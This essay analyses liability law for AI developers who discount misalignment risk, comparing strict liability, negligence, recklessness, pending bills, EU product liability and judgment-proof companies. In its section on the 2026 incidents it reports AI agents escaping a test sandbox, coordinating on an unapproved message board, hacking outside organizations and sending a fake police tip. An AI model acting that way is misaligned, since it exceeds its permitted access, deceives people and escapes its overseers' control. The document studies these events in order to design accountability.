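Let x be the amount of precaution, c(x) its cost, h the harm and d the damages. The injurer thinks the probability of harm is pᵢ(x), and the victim thinks it is pᵥ(x). Under strict liability, the injurer adds precautions until the next unit costs as much as the damages it expects to avoid, so

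c′(x) = −pᵢ′(x) × d.

Under negligence, the lawmaker sets the standard by using the victim's beliefs, because the victim bears the loss if the injurer complies:

c′(x) = −pᵥ′(x) × h.

So the amount of care depends on the injurer's beliefs under strict liability and on the victim's beliefs under negligence. Franzoni adds that a highly optimistic injurer may prefer to fall short of the standard and accept liability. With the running example's figures, his condition for this is met when q is below one quarter.

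He prefers strict liability because of how he measures the cost of accidents. He counts each party's costs using that party's own beliefs, without treating either party's probabilities as correct. Shifting the loss to whoever thinks it less likely therefore makes both of them feel better off.

| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Does it buy the safeguard? | No | Yes |
| Chance of the $10 billion harm, by the outside estimate | 2% | 0.5% |
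| Total cost, each party using its own beliefs | $60 million | $100 million |
| Total cost, by the outside estimate | $200 million | $100 million |

Under strict liability with full compensation, the third parties expect no net loss and the developer expects to pay $60 million. Under negligence, the developer spends $50 million on the safeguard and the third parties bear an expected loss of $50 million. Strict liability looks $40 million cheaper in total if each party's costs are calculated from its own beliefs, but $100 million more expensive if the third parties are right.

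Because an agreement can rest on beliefs that can't both be true, Franzoni also applies a "no betting" test. A change passes if there is some single belief that would make it worthwhile for both sides if everyone shared it. A move from negligence to strict liability with ordinary damages passes, because everyone would gain if the injurer's beliefs were right. Damages far above the harm can fail, because they can lead injurers to spend more on precautions than even the most optimistic view of those precautions could justify.

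The model applies only if both sides' beliefs are reasonable, meaning compatible with the evidence, and a near-zero estimate of misalignment risk may not be. The model also assumes that compensation is a good substitute for safety, which makes sense for damage to a car but much less for the death of a relative. A lawmaker who mainly wants to prevent the harm should use the outside estimate of the risk rather than the developer's, and under that estimate negligence works better than strict liability for a developer who dismisses the risk.

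Franzoni (2015), in *Liability law and uncertainty spreading*, had earlier given a different reason to prefer negligence. When many people suffer related harms at once and the injurer has taken due care, negligence leaves the uncertainty spread among the victims, whereas strict liability would concentrate it on one company. He thinks negligence is particularly suitable for systematic harms. A fault in one widely used AI model could easily cause harms of that kind. But this argument is about who can best bear risk, and the victims would still have to bear their own losses.

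### Why courts may not know what reasonable care is

The strongest practical argument for strict liability is that it is easier for courts to apply. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that this is because courts don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Under negligence, a court in the running example would have to find out what the safeguard does, how well it works on this model and whether a cheaper method would have done as well. The calculation with P shows that negligence quickly loses its advantage if the developer expects a jury to be confused by the experts' disagreements.

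Industry custom won't always show whether a developer was negligent, because every developer may be skipping the same precaution. Courts aren't bound by custom, though. In 1932, Judge Hand's court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying working radios that could have warned of a storm, although most tug owners didn't supply them either. That precedent is useful when the precaution is as simple as a radio, but it is harder to apply to AI, where a court may have to determine whether a model behaves safely only when it is being tested.

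Negligence also gives developers little reason to invent new safeguards, since it requires only well-established ones. Weil notes that van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who disagree with him about much else, accept this advantage of strict liability.

For instance, a developer that already has the $50 million safeguard could spend $10 million on research with an even chance of finding a way to cut the remaining risk from 0.5% to 0.1%. Success would prevent $40 million of expected harm, so the research is worth $20 million. Under strict liability, an accurate developer funds it. Under negligence, the developer already owes no damages, so the research saves it nothing. But even under strict liability, a developer funds the research only if its q is above one half, so developers that already take the risk seriously have the most reason to look for new safeguards.

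### Proving fault, and deciding to build

A victim suing for negligence has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the injury. For a misaligned model, the evidence may be in training records and internal tests that only the developer has. There may also be no obvious mistake, since a company could follow every accepted practice and still release a system that behaves badly because those practices aren't good enough.

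Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the victim still has to connect the harm to the defendant. Weil gives an example of harm that no liability rule would cover. Meta releases a model openly, Chinese laboratories learn from it and move closer to the frontier, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that causes harm. It isn't plausible to hold Meta liable for that harm, even if its release started the chain of events.

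Lando argues in *Two advantages of the negligence rule* that having to prove fault gives victims a reason to bring forward information about what the injurer did, whereas under strict liability they have little reason to. Negligence suits over AI could therefore uncover failed tests and ignored warnings that regulators and other developers would want to know about. This depends on whether victims can get the information. A lone plaintiff who can't afford experts won't uncover much, but an insurer that has paid thousands of claims might.

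Strict liability also affects whether developers build or release a system, whereas negligence mostly does not. This is why the release worth $80 million went ahead only under negligence.

That advantage also shrinks as q falls. A developer with q = 0.9 buys the safeguard under both rules. Under strict liability it releases only systems that it expects to earn more than $95 million, compared with $50 million under negligence. At q = 0.3, the developer's choices under negligence are the same, but under strict liability it skips the safeguard and releases any system that it expects to earn more than $60 million. Strict liability then deters only the releases worth between $50 million and $60 million, and the systems that are still released are four times as likely to cause the disaster as they would be with the safeguard.

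The better rule depends on which developers the lawmaker is worried about. Strict liability induces more precaution from developers who roughly agree with outside estimates of misalignment risk, but negligence can induce more from those who think the risk is moderately lower, provided the standard of care is clear and victims can prove a breach.

### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

American courts could apply strict liability to AI without a new statute if they classed it as an "abnormally dangerous activity", a category that includes blasting. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, such an activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

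Weil argues that training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties could qualify for strict liability. Careful engineering usually keeps the danger from ordinary software small, but frontier AI might still pose a serious risk even with the best available care.

The requirement that the activity be uncommon is harder to meet than it looks. Very few companies train frontier models, which seems to help Weil. But the Restatement's commentary treats electricity lines as common even though a single company may run them all, because the wires reach most people's homes. A defendant could make the same argument about a chatbot. Weil's best answer is to define the activity narrowly, as developing systems that their makers can't reliably control, so that it doesn't cover every use of AI. A court that agreed with Shavell could also regard the requirement as a mistake,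 but a trial judge will usually have to apply it.

The doctrine is also limited to physical harm. It might cover a misaligned agent that disables a hospital's equipment, but one that empties strangers' bank accounts would cause only financial loss, and the victims would probably need a different claim or a new statute.

A judge must also find the danger "highly significant" before applying this doctrine, and a dismissive developer would bring its own experts to deny that it is. The trial would then reopen the dispute over the size of the risk, which Weil hoped liability would avoid. The judge would at least have an actual accident to examine, which a legislature may not have. But until some court rules, a developer can assume that the doctrine won't apply, so the doctrine does little to influence what it builds.

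Weil would rather have legislatures settle the matter than wait for judges to do it. He stresses that the expectation of liability changes behavior more than the eventual award does, and that a statute can create this expectation before the first case.

### Gap-filler or centerpiece

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung favor a smaller role for tort law, which they describe as a "gap-filler" until lawmakers adopt meaningful regulation. They also worry that strict liability might hinder innovation. Weil replies that strict liability, properly applied, discourages only activities whose risks exceed their benefits.

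That reply works if the developer collects most of the benefits. Suppose a release costs $100 million in total, including the safeguard and the remaining risk. The developer would earn $80 million from it, and the public would get another $60 million in benefits that the developer can't charge for. Strict liability would stop the release even though it is worth $40 million more than it costs, while negligence would allow it. Weil would subsidize the public benefit directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers impose risks on strangers. That is cleaner in principle, but it depends on a government that can tell which AI projects deserve the money.

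He also thinks regulation would reduce innovation more than liability would for the same reduction in risk. An agency has to set rules for technology that the companies understand better, so some rules will be too strict and others too lax. A company facing liability can choose the cheapest way to reduce the harm. The argument is reasonable for a company with q near 1. But regulation has an advantage with a dismissive developer, which must follow the agency's crude rule whatever it believes about the risk.

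Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, distrusts courts to settle technical standards. He worries that judges and juries without expertise would make policy one lawsuit at a time, with unpredictable results. His 2025 proposal would let private bodies, overseen by government, certify AI developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of the models.

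Ball's worry counts more against negligence than against strict liability, since negligence requires a jury to judge the engineering. Weil also answers that juries routinely rely on experts brought by the two sides, and that juries know more than a regulator did beforehand because they can see how the system failed. This is fair, but it doesn't make their verdicts predictable, and a developer needs predictability when deciding whether to buy a safeguard.

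Certification could help by stating the required care in advance. If an uncertified developer were then nearly sure to lose a negligence suit, P would approach 1 and the threshold would return to about one quarter. But the protection Ball proposes covers only misuse. Extending it to misalignment would give developers a reason to meet the certifier's standard but not to exceed it. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer who expected never to be sued would also have little reason to join.

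According to Weil, van der Merwe and colleagues fear that irrational AI companies will blunder ahead despite the liability risk, which is nearly the problem of developers who dismiss misalignment risk. Weil calls the concern important and doesn't claim that strict liability solves it. He proposes compulsory insurance, which would bring in a "more cautious decision-maker" and make the developer face a price for the risk as soon as it deploys a dangerous system.

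## Checking whether the legal test turns on what the developer believed

A developer that dismisses misalignment risk expects to pay little in liability. Under some legal tests it would also pay little after an accident, because the victim or prosecutor has to prove that the developer knew about the danger.

Suppose two developers each release the system in the running example without the $50 million safeguard, and each system causes $10 billion of harm. The first developer never looked into misalignment because its leaders sincerely thought the idea was nonsense. The second commissioned an internal study before release, which estimated the risk at 2%.

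### The four tests

Under strict liability, both developers pay if the victims show that the system caused the harm. The court has no reason to ask what anyone at the company believed.

Negligence also produces the same result for both, at least in principle, because the court compares the defendant with a reasonable person. In the classic English case, *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a farmer named Menlove stacked hay close to cottages belonging to Vaughan. Stacked hay can ignite by itself, and neighbors warned Menlove about it for weeks, but he said he would chance it. The stack caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgment and shouldn't suffer for lacking the highest order of intelligence. The judges held him to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence, because a rule that followed each person's own judgment would be "as variable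 as the length of the foot of each individual". A developer that sincerely dismisses misalignment is in much the same position as Menlove.

Recklessness, by contrast, can depend on what the developer believed. In American criminal law it usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, which someone who doesn't believe in the risk can't do. Civil courts often use a broader definition. The Restatement (Third) of Torts also counts a person as reckless if they know facts that would make the risk obvious to someone else in their situation, and a precaution would have been a very small burden compared with the danger. A developer that had watched its own agents attack test servers might be reckless on that definition, whatever it believed about the cause. But a judge may hesitate to call a risk obvious when well-known scientists deny that it exists.

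Because punitive damages generally require recklessness or malice, they often depend on belief too. California requires clear and convincing evidence, and its definition of malice includes "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". When the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent generally must have shown that disregard. A junior engineer's worried memo may therefore not be enough if it never reached anyone senior. A founder who refuses to hear about the risk gives the company some protection unless lawmakers drop the malice requirement.

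Crimes that require intent are even harder to prove. Even the second developer didn't intend the harm, since it knew of a 2% risk but neither wanted an accident nor was sure one would happen. It is more exposed to charges that require only recklessness, such as manslaughter in many states. Prosecutors can sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Supreme Court patent case, limited this to defendants who believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A developer that strongly suspects a problem and cancels the tests to avoid confirming it meets both conditions, while one that sees nothing to test for doesn't meet the first.

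| Test | What the court has to decide | The developer that never looked | The developer that studied the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Whether the system caused the harm | Pays | Pays |
| Negligence | Whether a reasonable developer would have taken more care | Pays | Pays |
| Recklessness, the usual ground for punitive damages | Whether it consciously disregarded a known risk | Probably escapes | Probably does not escape |
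| Criminal intent | Whether it meant to do what the law forbids | Escapes | Probably escapes, but could face a charge based on recklessness |

### How disbelief gets back into a negligence case

The negligence row of the table assumes that the court uses the outside estimate of the risk. A defendant can argue against using that estimate in several ways.

The first is foreseeability. A reasonable person guards only against harm they could have foreseen, and under the Restatement, courts weigh the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it. Experts' estimates of the likelihood of harm from misalignment differ by orders of magnitude, so a developer could call expert witnesses who share Yann LeCun's view that an AI takeover is science fiction. The developer would only have to persuade the jury that the true risk was less than a third of the outside estimate.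 In that case, the safeguard would have cost more than it was worth, and skipping it would have been reasonable.

In some states, a doctor who follows a method accepted by a respectable minority of doctors is not negligent merely because most doctors would have done something else. Courts have mostly limited this rule to medicine. If they extended it to AI engineering, a sincere minority opinion about misalignment could become a complete defense.

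Hindsight, by contrast, will make juries harsher on dismissive developers. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, and asked others, who knew that the flood had happened, whether the city had been negligent to go without it. Only 24% of the first group wanted the precaution, but 57% of the second group found the city negligent. Similarly, a jury that has just heard about $10 billion of damage may find it hard to believe that nobody could have foreseen it. But harsher juries won't change what a developer does beforehand unless the developer expects an accident and a trial.

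Industry custom can help or hurt a dismissive developer, depending on what its competitors do. If none of them uses the safeguard, the developer can present their shared disbelief in the risk as normal practice. A court may reject that argument, but a jury could find it persuasive. If most of them do use it, the developer has to justify departing from that practice. Because Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models in the autumn of 2026, a company that released a comparable system without similar checks would have a harder time in court than a year earlier.

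The developer can also contest causation. A victim who argues that a reasonable developer would have run a particular test for deceptive behavior must also show that the test would have caught the problem and that the developer would have acted on the result. If each step has a 70% chance, both together have a 49% chance, just short of "more likely than not". A developer that never ran the test has no results for the victim's experts to examine. It can also attribute the accident to something a jury may find easier to understand than misalignment, such as a careless user or a flaw in the sandbox.

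### The reward for not looking

Liability alone gives even a fairly dismissive developer some reason to investigate. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the outsiders are right about the risk and a 90% chance that there is no risk, so its belief factor is 0.1. The developer would learn which is true from a good study.

- Without the study, it skips the safeguard and expects to pay 10% of $200 million, or $20 million.
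- With the study, there is a 10% chance that it learns the risk is real. It would then buy the safeguard, for a total cost of $100 million under strict liability, so it expects to pay $10 million.

The study is therefore worth up to $10 million to this developer. (At a belief factor of 0.001, the same calculation gives $100,000.)

But the study also leaves a document that victims can use. Suppose the developer buys the safeguard, the remaining 0.5% risk comes true, and a jury reads that the company knew its system might still fail. If the jury then adds punitive damages equal to the compensation, the study's expected value to the developer is only $5 million. If it adds twice the compensation, the expected value is zero, and above that the developer is better off not commissioning the study. A developer whose founder would ignore the results has even less reason to commission it, because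 the developer would get only the damaging document.

A jury might punish even a company that took precautions, since juries have punished companies for how they analyzed risk. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion, nearly all of it punitive, to six people burned when their car's fuel tank exploded. A central exhibit was a 1973 memo in which an engineer calculated that deaths in fuel fires cost the company $2.40 per car. The trial judge later cut the total to about $1.2 billion.

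In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who studies how people value risks to life, tested how jurors react when a company has weighed safety against cost. Nearly 500 adults who were eligible for jury service read about a carmaker sued over deaths that a design change could have prevented. In some versions, the company had compared the cost of the change with the value of the lives it would save, and the value it placed on a life varied. Doing the analysis didn't protect the company, and tended to increase the punitive damages that participants wanted. A company that had valued life more highly could expect to pay more, even though a higher value should have led it to build safer cars. Viscusi's explanation is that jurors who want to send a message anchor on the company's number and pick a larger one.

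Viscusi's participants only read short scenarios, while real juries hear lawyers and deliberate. In 2008 the Supreme Court declined to rely on mock-jury research that included a book Viscusi co-wrote, because Exxon had partly funded the research. His results are strongest as evidence about analyses that weigh lives against money. Jurors might respond much better to a developer's report that lists failed tests and the repairs that followed.

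Companies' lawyers are already cautious about what gets written down. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how insurers supply lawyers to oversee investigations of cyberattacks, partly to keep the findings out of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Some of those lawyers don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, so insurers often can't learn which safeguards work. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods, 2023) drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. It found that lawyers told investigators to leave out recommendations, limited who inside the company could see the conclusions, and sometimes asked for no written report.

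This evidence concerns breaches that had already happened. Research before a release is somewhat different, since a developer needs written results to improve its models. But developers have the same fear of discovery. Schwarcz and Wolff expect greater liability for AI to lead to more legal maneuvering without necessarily making the systems safer. They prefer reporting laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards.

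Compulsory testing largely removes the incentive to stay ignorant, because a developer can't avoid creating a written record of the risk by choosing not to study it. Courts could partly achieve this by treating the failure to test as negligence in itself. Lawmakers could also keep risk studies out of court, just as a federal rule of evidence already stops victims from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. But for misalignment, the developer's own studies may be the best evidence a victim has. Strict liability reduces this conflict because victims don't need the studies to win compensation and would use them mainly to seek punitive damages.

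### The incidents of 2026

These questions became practical in July 2026. OpenAI was testing advanced models in a sandbox when they broke out and attacked Hugging Face, an AI software company. OpenAI reported on July 21 that its agents were responsible, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The evaluation group METR later found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unapproved message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack. The damage seems to have been small. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, describes the stolen data, which were answers to a test of hacking skill, as fairly benign. But he also cites reporting that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

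Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations and disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to the live systems of three organizations (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). By the end of September, AI companies had also disclosed break-ins at government websites. In October, Anthropic reported that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

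A negligence claim over the Hugging Face attack looks plausible. The victim could point to the weak sandbox and the days that passed before OpenAI noticed, without having to prove anything about the model's aims. Strict product liability fits less well, because it generally covers products that a company has sold or distributed, and OpenAI was still testing these models. Porcaro would apply the older rule for ultrahazardous activities such as blasting, but that rule generally covers only physical harm.

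Recklessness would depend on what OpenAI's leaders knew before July. After July, developers can't easily claim that they had never heard of agents escaping a test. Whether that knowledge proves recklessness depends on how broadly a court describes the risk. A developer that accepts LeCun's explanation knows that sandboxes leak, so it may be reckless if it uses another leaky one. But it can still argue that it never imagined a $10 billion catastrophe, and so never consciously disregarded the risk of one.

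Criminal law has the largest gap. Rep. Ted Lieu's office noted that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. But the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and no one at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Cohen and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a company could face liability under that law when an autonomous agent does the hacking. Eastland reported that President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, but prosecutors would need a crime to charge.

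Weil made the same point in October, in remarks that Stanciuc quotes. He warned that an agent could do something a person would be prosecuted for, and that current law might leave nobody responsible. The gap extends to civil law. If a company's employee defrauds a stranger in the course of the job, the company usually has to pay, however carefully its managers behaved, because the law attributes the employee's wrong to the employer. An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't legally commit fraud, so there is no wrong to attribute to the company. A stranger deceived by an agent has to show that the company itself was negligent, and a company that followed accepted practice may not have been. Later that month, Weil (2026) proposed three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

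### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced their AI Agent Accountability Act around the time of a September 30 Senate hearing on rogue AI. The act would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Accounts of the legal test for developers differ, and the difference matters a great deal for a developer who dismisses misalignment risk.

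Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley planned to make AI companies liable for "reckless design" and users liable for reckless deployment. If courts read "reckless" in its criminal sense, a developer that sincerely expected no trouble could escape liability. A fuller account on a Taiwanese news site, 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), reports that a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and "knew or should have known" that its agent was capable of hacking.

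The second version is much better suited to developers who dismiss misalignment. A developer who sincerely believes its agent would never attack anyone would still find it hard to deny that the agent can hack, because companies measure hacking ability and publish the scores. The "should have known" standard also removes the advantage of not measuring that ability. The parties could still argue about which safeguards are reasonable, and the disagreement among experts would matter again there. The bill covers only hacking, however, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that caused the same loss by lying to people.

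Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Founders can't insure against prison, so they may take this threat more seriously than a fine the company would pay. But it has little effect on a founder who is certain the agent will never hack anyone.

At the September hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, which Congress wrote with human offenders in mind. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested two changes. Congress could let consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an agent commits a cyberattack, and it could impose strict liability for deaths and serious physical injuries connected with such an attack. The developer's beliefs would be irrelevant to a strict liability claim. But Ohm's strict liability wouldn't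 cover the $10 billion harm in the running example if that harm were purely financial.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, went further in the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which she released as a discussion draft on October 7, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, explains that the bill is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A developer would have to pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care, so neither its beliefs nor those of a reasonable developer would matter in court. This responds to Hawthorne's worry, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, that negligence may be inadequate if no amount of reasonable care can remove the risk. But a developer would still use its own estimate of the risk to work out what it expected to pay, so one with a belief factor below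 one third would still skip the safeguard.

Two earlier proposals were broader. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI systems. One ground for suing is that the developer failed to use reasonable care in the design, according to the text on congress.wiki. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary also lists failure to warn, breach of warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, victims could sue for negligence or under strict liability, for financial as well as physical harm. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", they wouldn't have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. This would help them against a developer that says nobody knows how to align a model any better, but much less if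 they first had to convince the jury that the danger was real.

| Proposal | When the developer is liable | Whether sincere disbelief could be a defense |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy, as Roll Call describes the plan | Reckless design | Yes, if "reckless" means conscious disregard |
| Hawley and Murphy, as 葉 describes the bill | No reasonable safeguards, and it knew or should have known the agent could hack | Hardly, except in arguing about what is reasonable |
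| Trahan's CLAIM Act draft | Harm by its agents, even with reasonable care | No |
| AI LEAD Act | Careless design, among other grounds | Only by disputing what was reasonable |
| Blackburn's draft | Negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty | Under the negligence claim, by disputing what was foreseeable |

Despite these proposals, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found essential gaps in liability as of December 2, especially for the developers of AI models.

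### European law

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, the developer's beliefs are largely irrelevant. The directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

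The developer's only defense concerning knowledge is that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This must hold for the whole period in which the developer controls the product, so a developer that keeps updating its model can't rely on what scientists knew on the day of release.

This defense gives dismissive developers only a narrow opening. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same defense in the earlier directive. It held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew or what was usual in the industry. Advocate General Tesauro, the court's adviser in that case, went further and said that a single isolated scientific opinion about the danger could be enough to make it foreseeable. Researchers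 have published warnings about misalignment for years, so a developer could hardly call the general danger undiscoverable. It would have a better chance with a particular defect that no existing test could have found, and such defects may not be rare in current AI models.

The larger weakness is the kind of damage the directive covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. The directive excludes property and data used only for work, as well as purely financial losses. If it covered only $1 billion of the $10 billion harm, the safeguard would save the developer 1.5% of $1 billion, or $15 million, and even a developer with perfectly accurate beliefs wouldn't spend $50 million on it. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive, both because it is a company and because OpenAI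 had not yet put the models on the market.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Victims would still have had to show that the developer was at fault, but courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's behavior, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European business that loses money to a misaligned agent therefore depends on national law, under which it usually has to prove that the developer was at fault.

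## Checking whether the company could pay

A developer that loses in court can pay only what it has. If victims win $10 billion from a company worth $1 billion, they collect $1 billion at most, and a company that expects this has less reason to be careful. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes this effect and counts a company as judgment-proof if it couldn't pay a judgment in full, even if it could pay part. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability just like one that brings $30,000, because either would take everything.

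So a company with assets A, facing a probability p of causing harm D, expects to pay

p × min(A, D),

where min(A, D) is the smaller of the two amounts.

### How low assets weaken the incentive

Suppose the developer in the running example accepts the outside estimate of the risk but has only $1 billion. Under strict liability, the $50 million safeguard lowers its chance of losing that $1 billion from 2% to 0.5%, which saves it $15 million on average. Under negligence, if the safeguard counts as reasonable care, buying it removes the 2% chance of having to pay and saves $20 million on average. The developer doesn't buy it under either rule, although it would spare third parties $150 million of expected harm. The developer would need about $3.3 billion in assets for the safeguard to be worth buying under strict liability, or $2.5 billion under negligence. Shavell also found that limited assets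 weaken the incentive to take care less under negligence than under strict liability.

Low assets also distort the decision to release a system. Without the safeguard, the $1 billion developer expects to pay $20 million, so it releases any system that would earn more than $20 million, even though the expected harm is $200 million. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

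His model treats care as effort rather than money. When a company spends money on a safeguard, victims can no longer take that money after an accident, so a company that might go bankrupt in effect gets its safeguards at a discount. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) finds that strict liability can then produce more care than negligence. But the discount is tiny for rare disasters. A developer that buys the safeguard has a 0.5% chance of bankruptcy, so its discount is 0.5% of $50 million, or $250,000, which is too little to change the results above.

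### Low assets combined with low belief

A developer that doubts the risk uses a lower probability in the formula, and limited assets reduce the damages it could pay. The formula multiplies the two, so the discounts multiply as well. A developer with $1 billion and a belief factor of 0.1 values the safeguard at $1.5 million under strict liability and $2 million under negligence. The table shows what fraction of the outside probability estimate a developer has to believe before it will spend the $50 million on the safeguard.

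| Developer's assets | Lowest q at which it buys, strict liability | Lowest q at which it buys, negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | None is high enough | None is high enough |
| $3 billion | None is high enough | 0.83 |
| $6 billion | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| $10 billion or more | 0.33 | 0.25 |

An accurate developer with $1 billion and a dismissive one with $10 billion and a q of 0.1 both value the safeguard at $15 million under strict liability. Their decisions about it would look the same from outside, but they need different remedies. The accurate developer would buy the safeguard if the law required it to hold $4 billion before releasing anything. No asset requirement would change the dismissive developer's decision, because it can already pay for the whole harm but doesn't expect to have to.

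Asset requirements can also keep companies with few assets out of activities they ought to undertake, as Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. For example, a startup with $1 billion in assets might have a system that would earn $500 million, while the safeguard and the remaining risk would cost $100 million in total. A $4 billion asset requirement would stop the startup from releasing it.

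A poorly funded developer also has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Without the safeguard, a fair premium for $10 billion of cover would be $200 million. Because the developer has only $1 billion to lose, $180 million of that premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. If its belief factor is 0.1, the developer expects to lose $2 million by going uninsured, so the policy costs a hundred times what it seems to be worth to the developer.

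### Which developers could pay

In a 2025 article, Trout considered which AI companies could survive a bill of about $20 billion, his upper limit for what commercial insurers would cover for one company. The largest property and casualty policies he found, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators, were in the low billions, though some companies hold several. Trout found it very implausible that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be judgment-proof at $20 billion, because each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. These four could therefore pay for the $10 billion harm in the running example, and only disbelief in misalignment risk would stop them from counting the full $150 million saving.

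Trout's company figures date from July 2025, and the one for Anthropic is badly out of date. He put its value at about $60 billion and thought a sudden $20 billion bill could plausibly bankrupt it unless investors stepped in. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 opening path to a possible trillion-dollar IPO* reports that by June 2026 Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) listed it as one of three American companies that might go public that year at a valuation of more than $1 trillion.

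A valuation is what investors think future profits are worth, and a catastrophe could wipe out much of it in a day. But if Anthropic lost 90% of that $965 billion, it would still be worth nearly ten times the $10 billion harm, so its owners would have good reason to raise the money and keep it operating. Trout notes a general weakness of the simple model, which is that it counts only a company's current assets and ignores the profits the company would give up by going bankrupt.

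Victims might still have trouble collecting. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also has $750 billion in computing commitments, and missing some payments could trigger defaults on other agreements (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). In a bankruptcy, victims would compete with suppliers and lenders for the same money.

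Smaller laboratories have much less to lose. In mid-2025, Trout valued the French developer Mistral at about $6 billion and the American startup Imbue at about $1 billion. At those values, Mistral would have bought the safeguard under strict liability only if its belief factor were at least 0.56, and Imbue wouldn't have bought it at all. Victims might not recover even those amounts, because a startup's value lies mostly in its algorithms, brand and staff. California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses, so the staff can leave for a competitor.

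A startup may also expect to fail for commercial reasons before any accident happens. In a model by Evans and Gilpatric that Trout discusses, companies whose main danger is low profits tend to take less care than those whose main danger is a lawsuit. Suppose a developer has $5 billion, believes the outside estimate, and thinks it has an even chance of going out of business before the harm occurs. The safeguard is then worth only $37.5 million to it under strict liability.

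At the other extreme, some harms would bankrupt any company. Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, damages would total $10 trillion, while Trout put the market values of the four giants in the low trillions. A company facing damages that large has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse.

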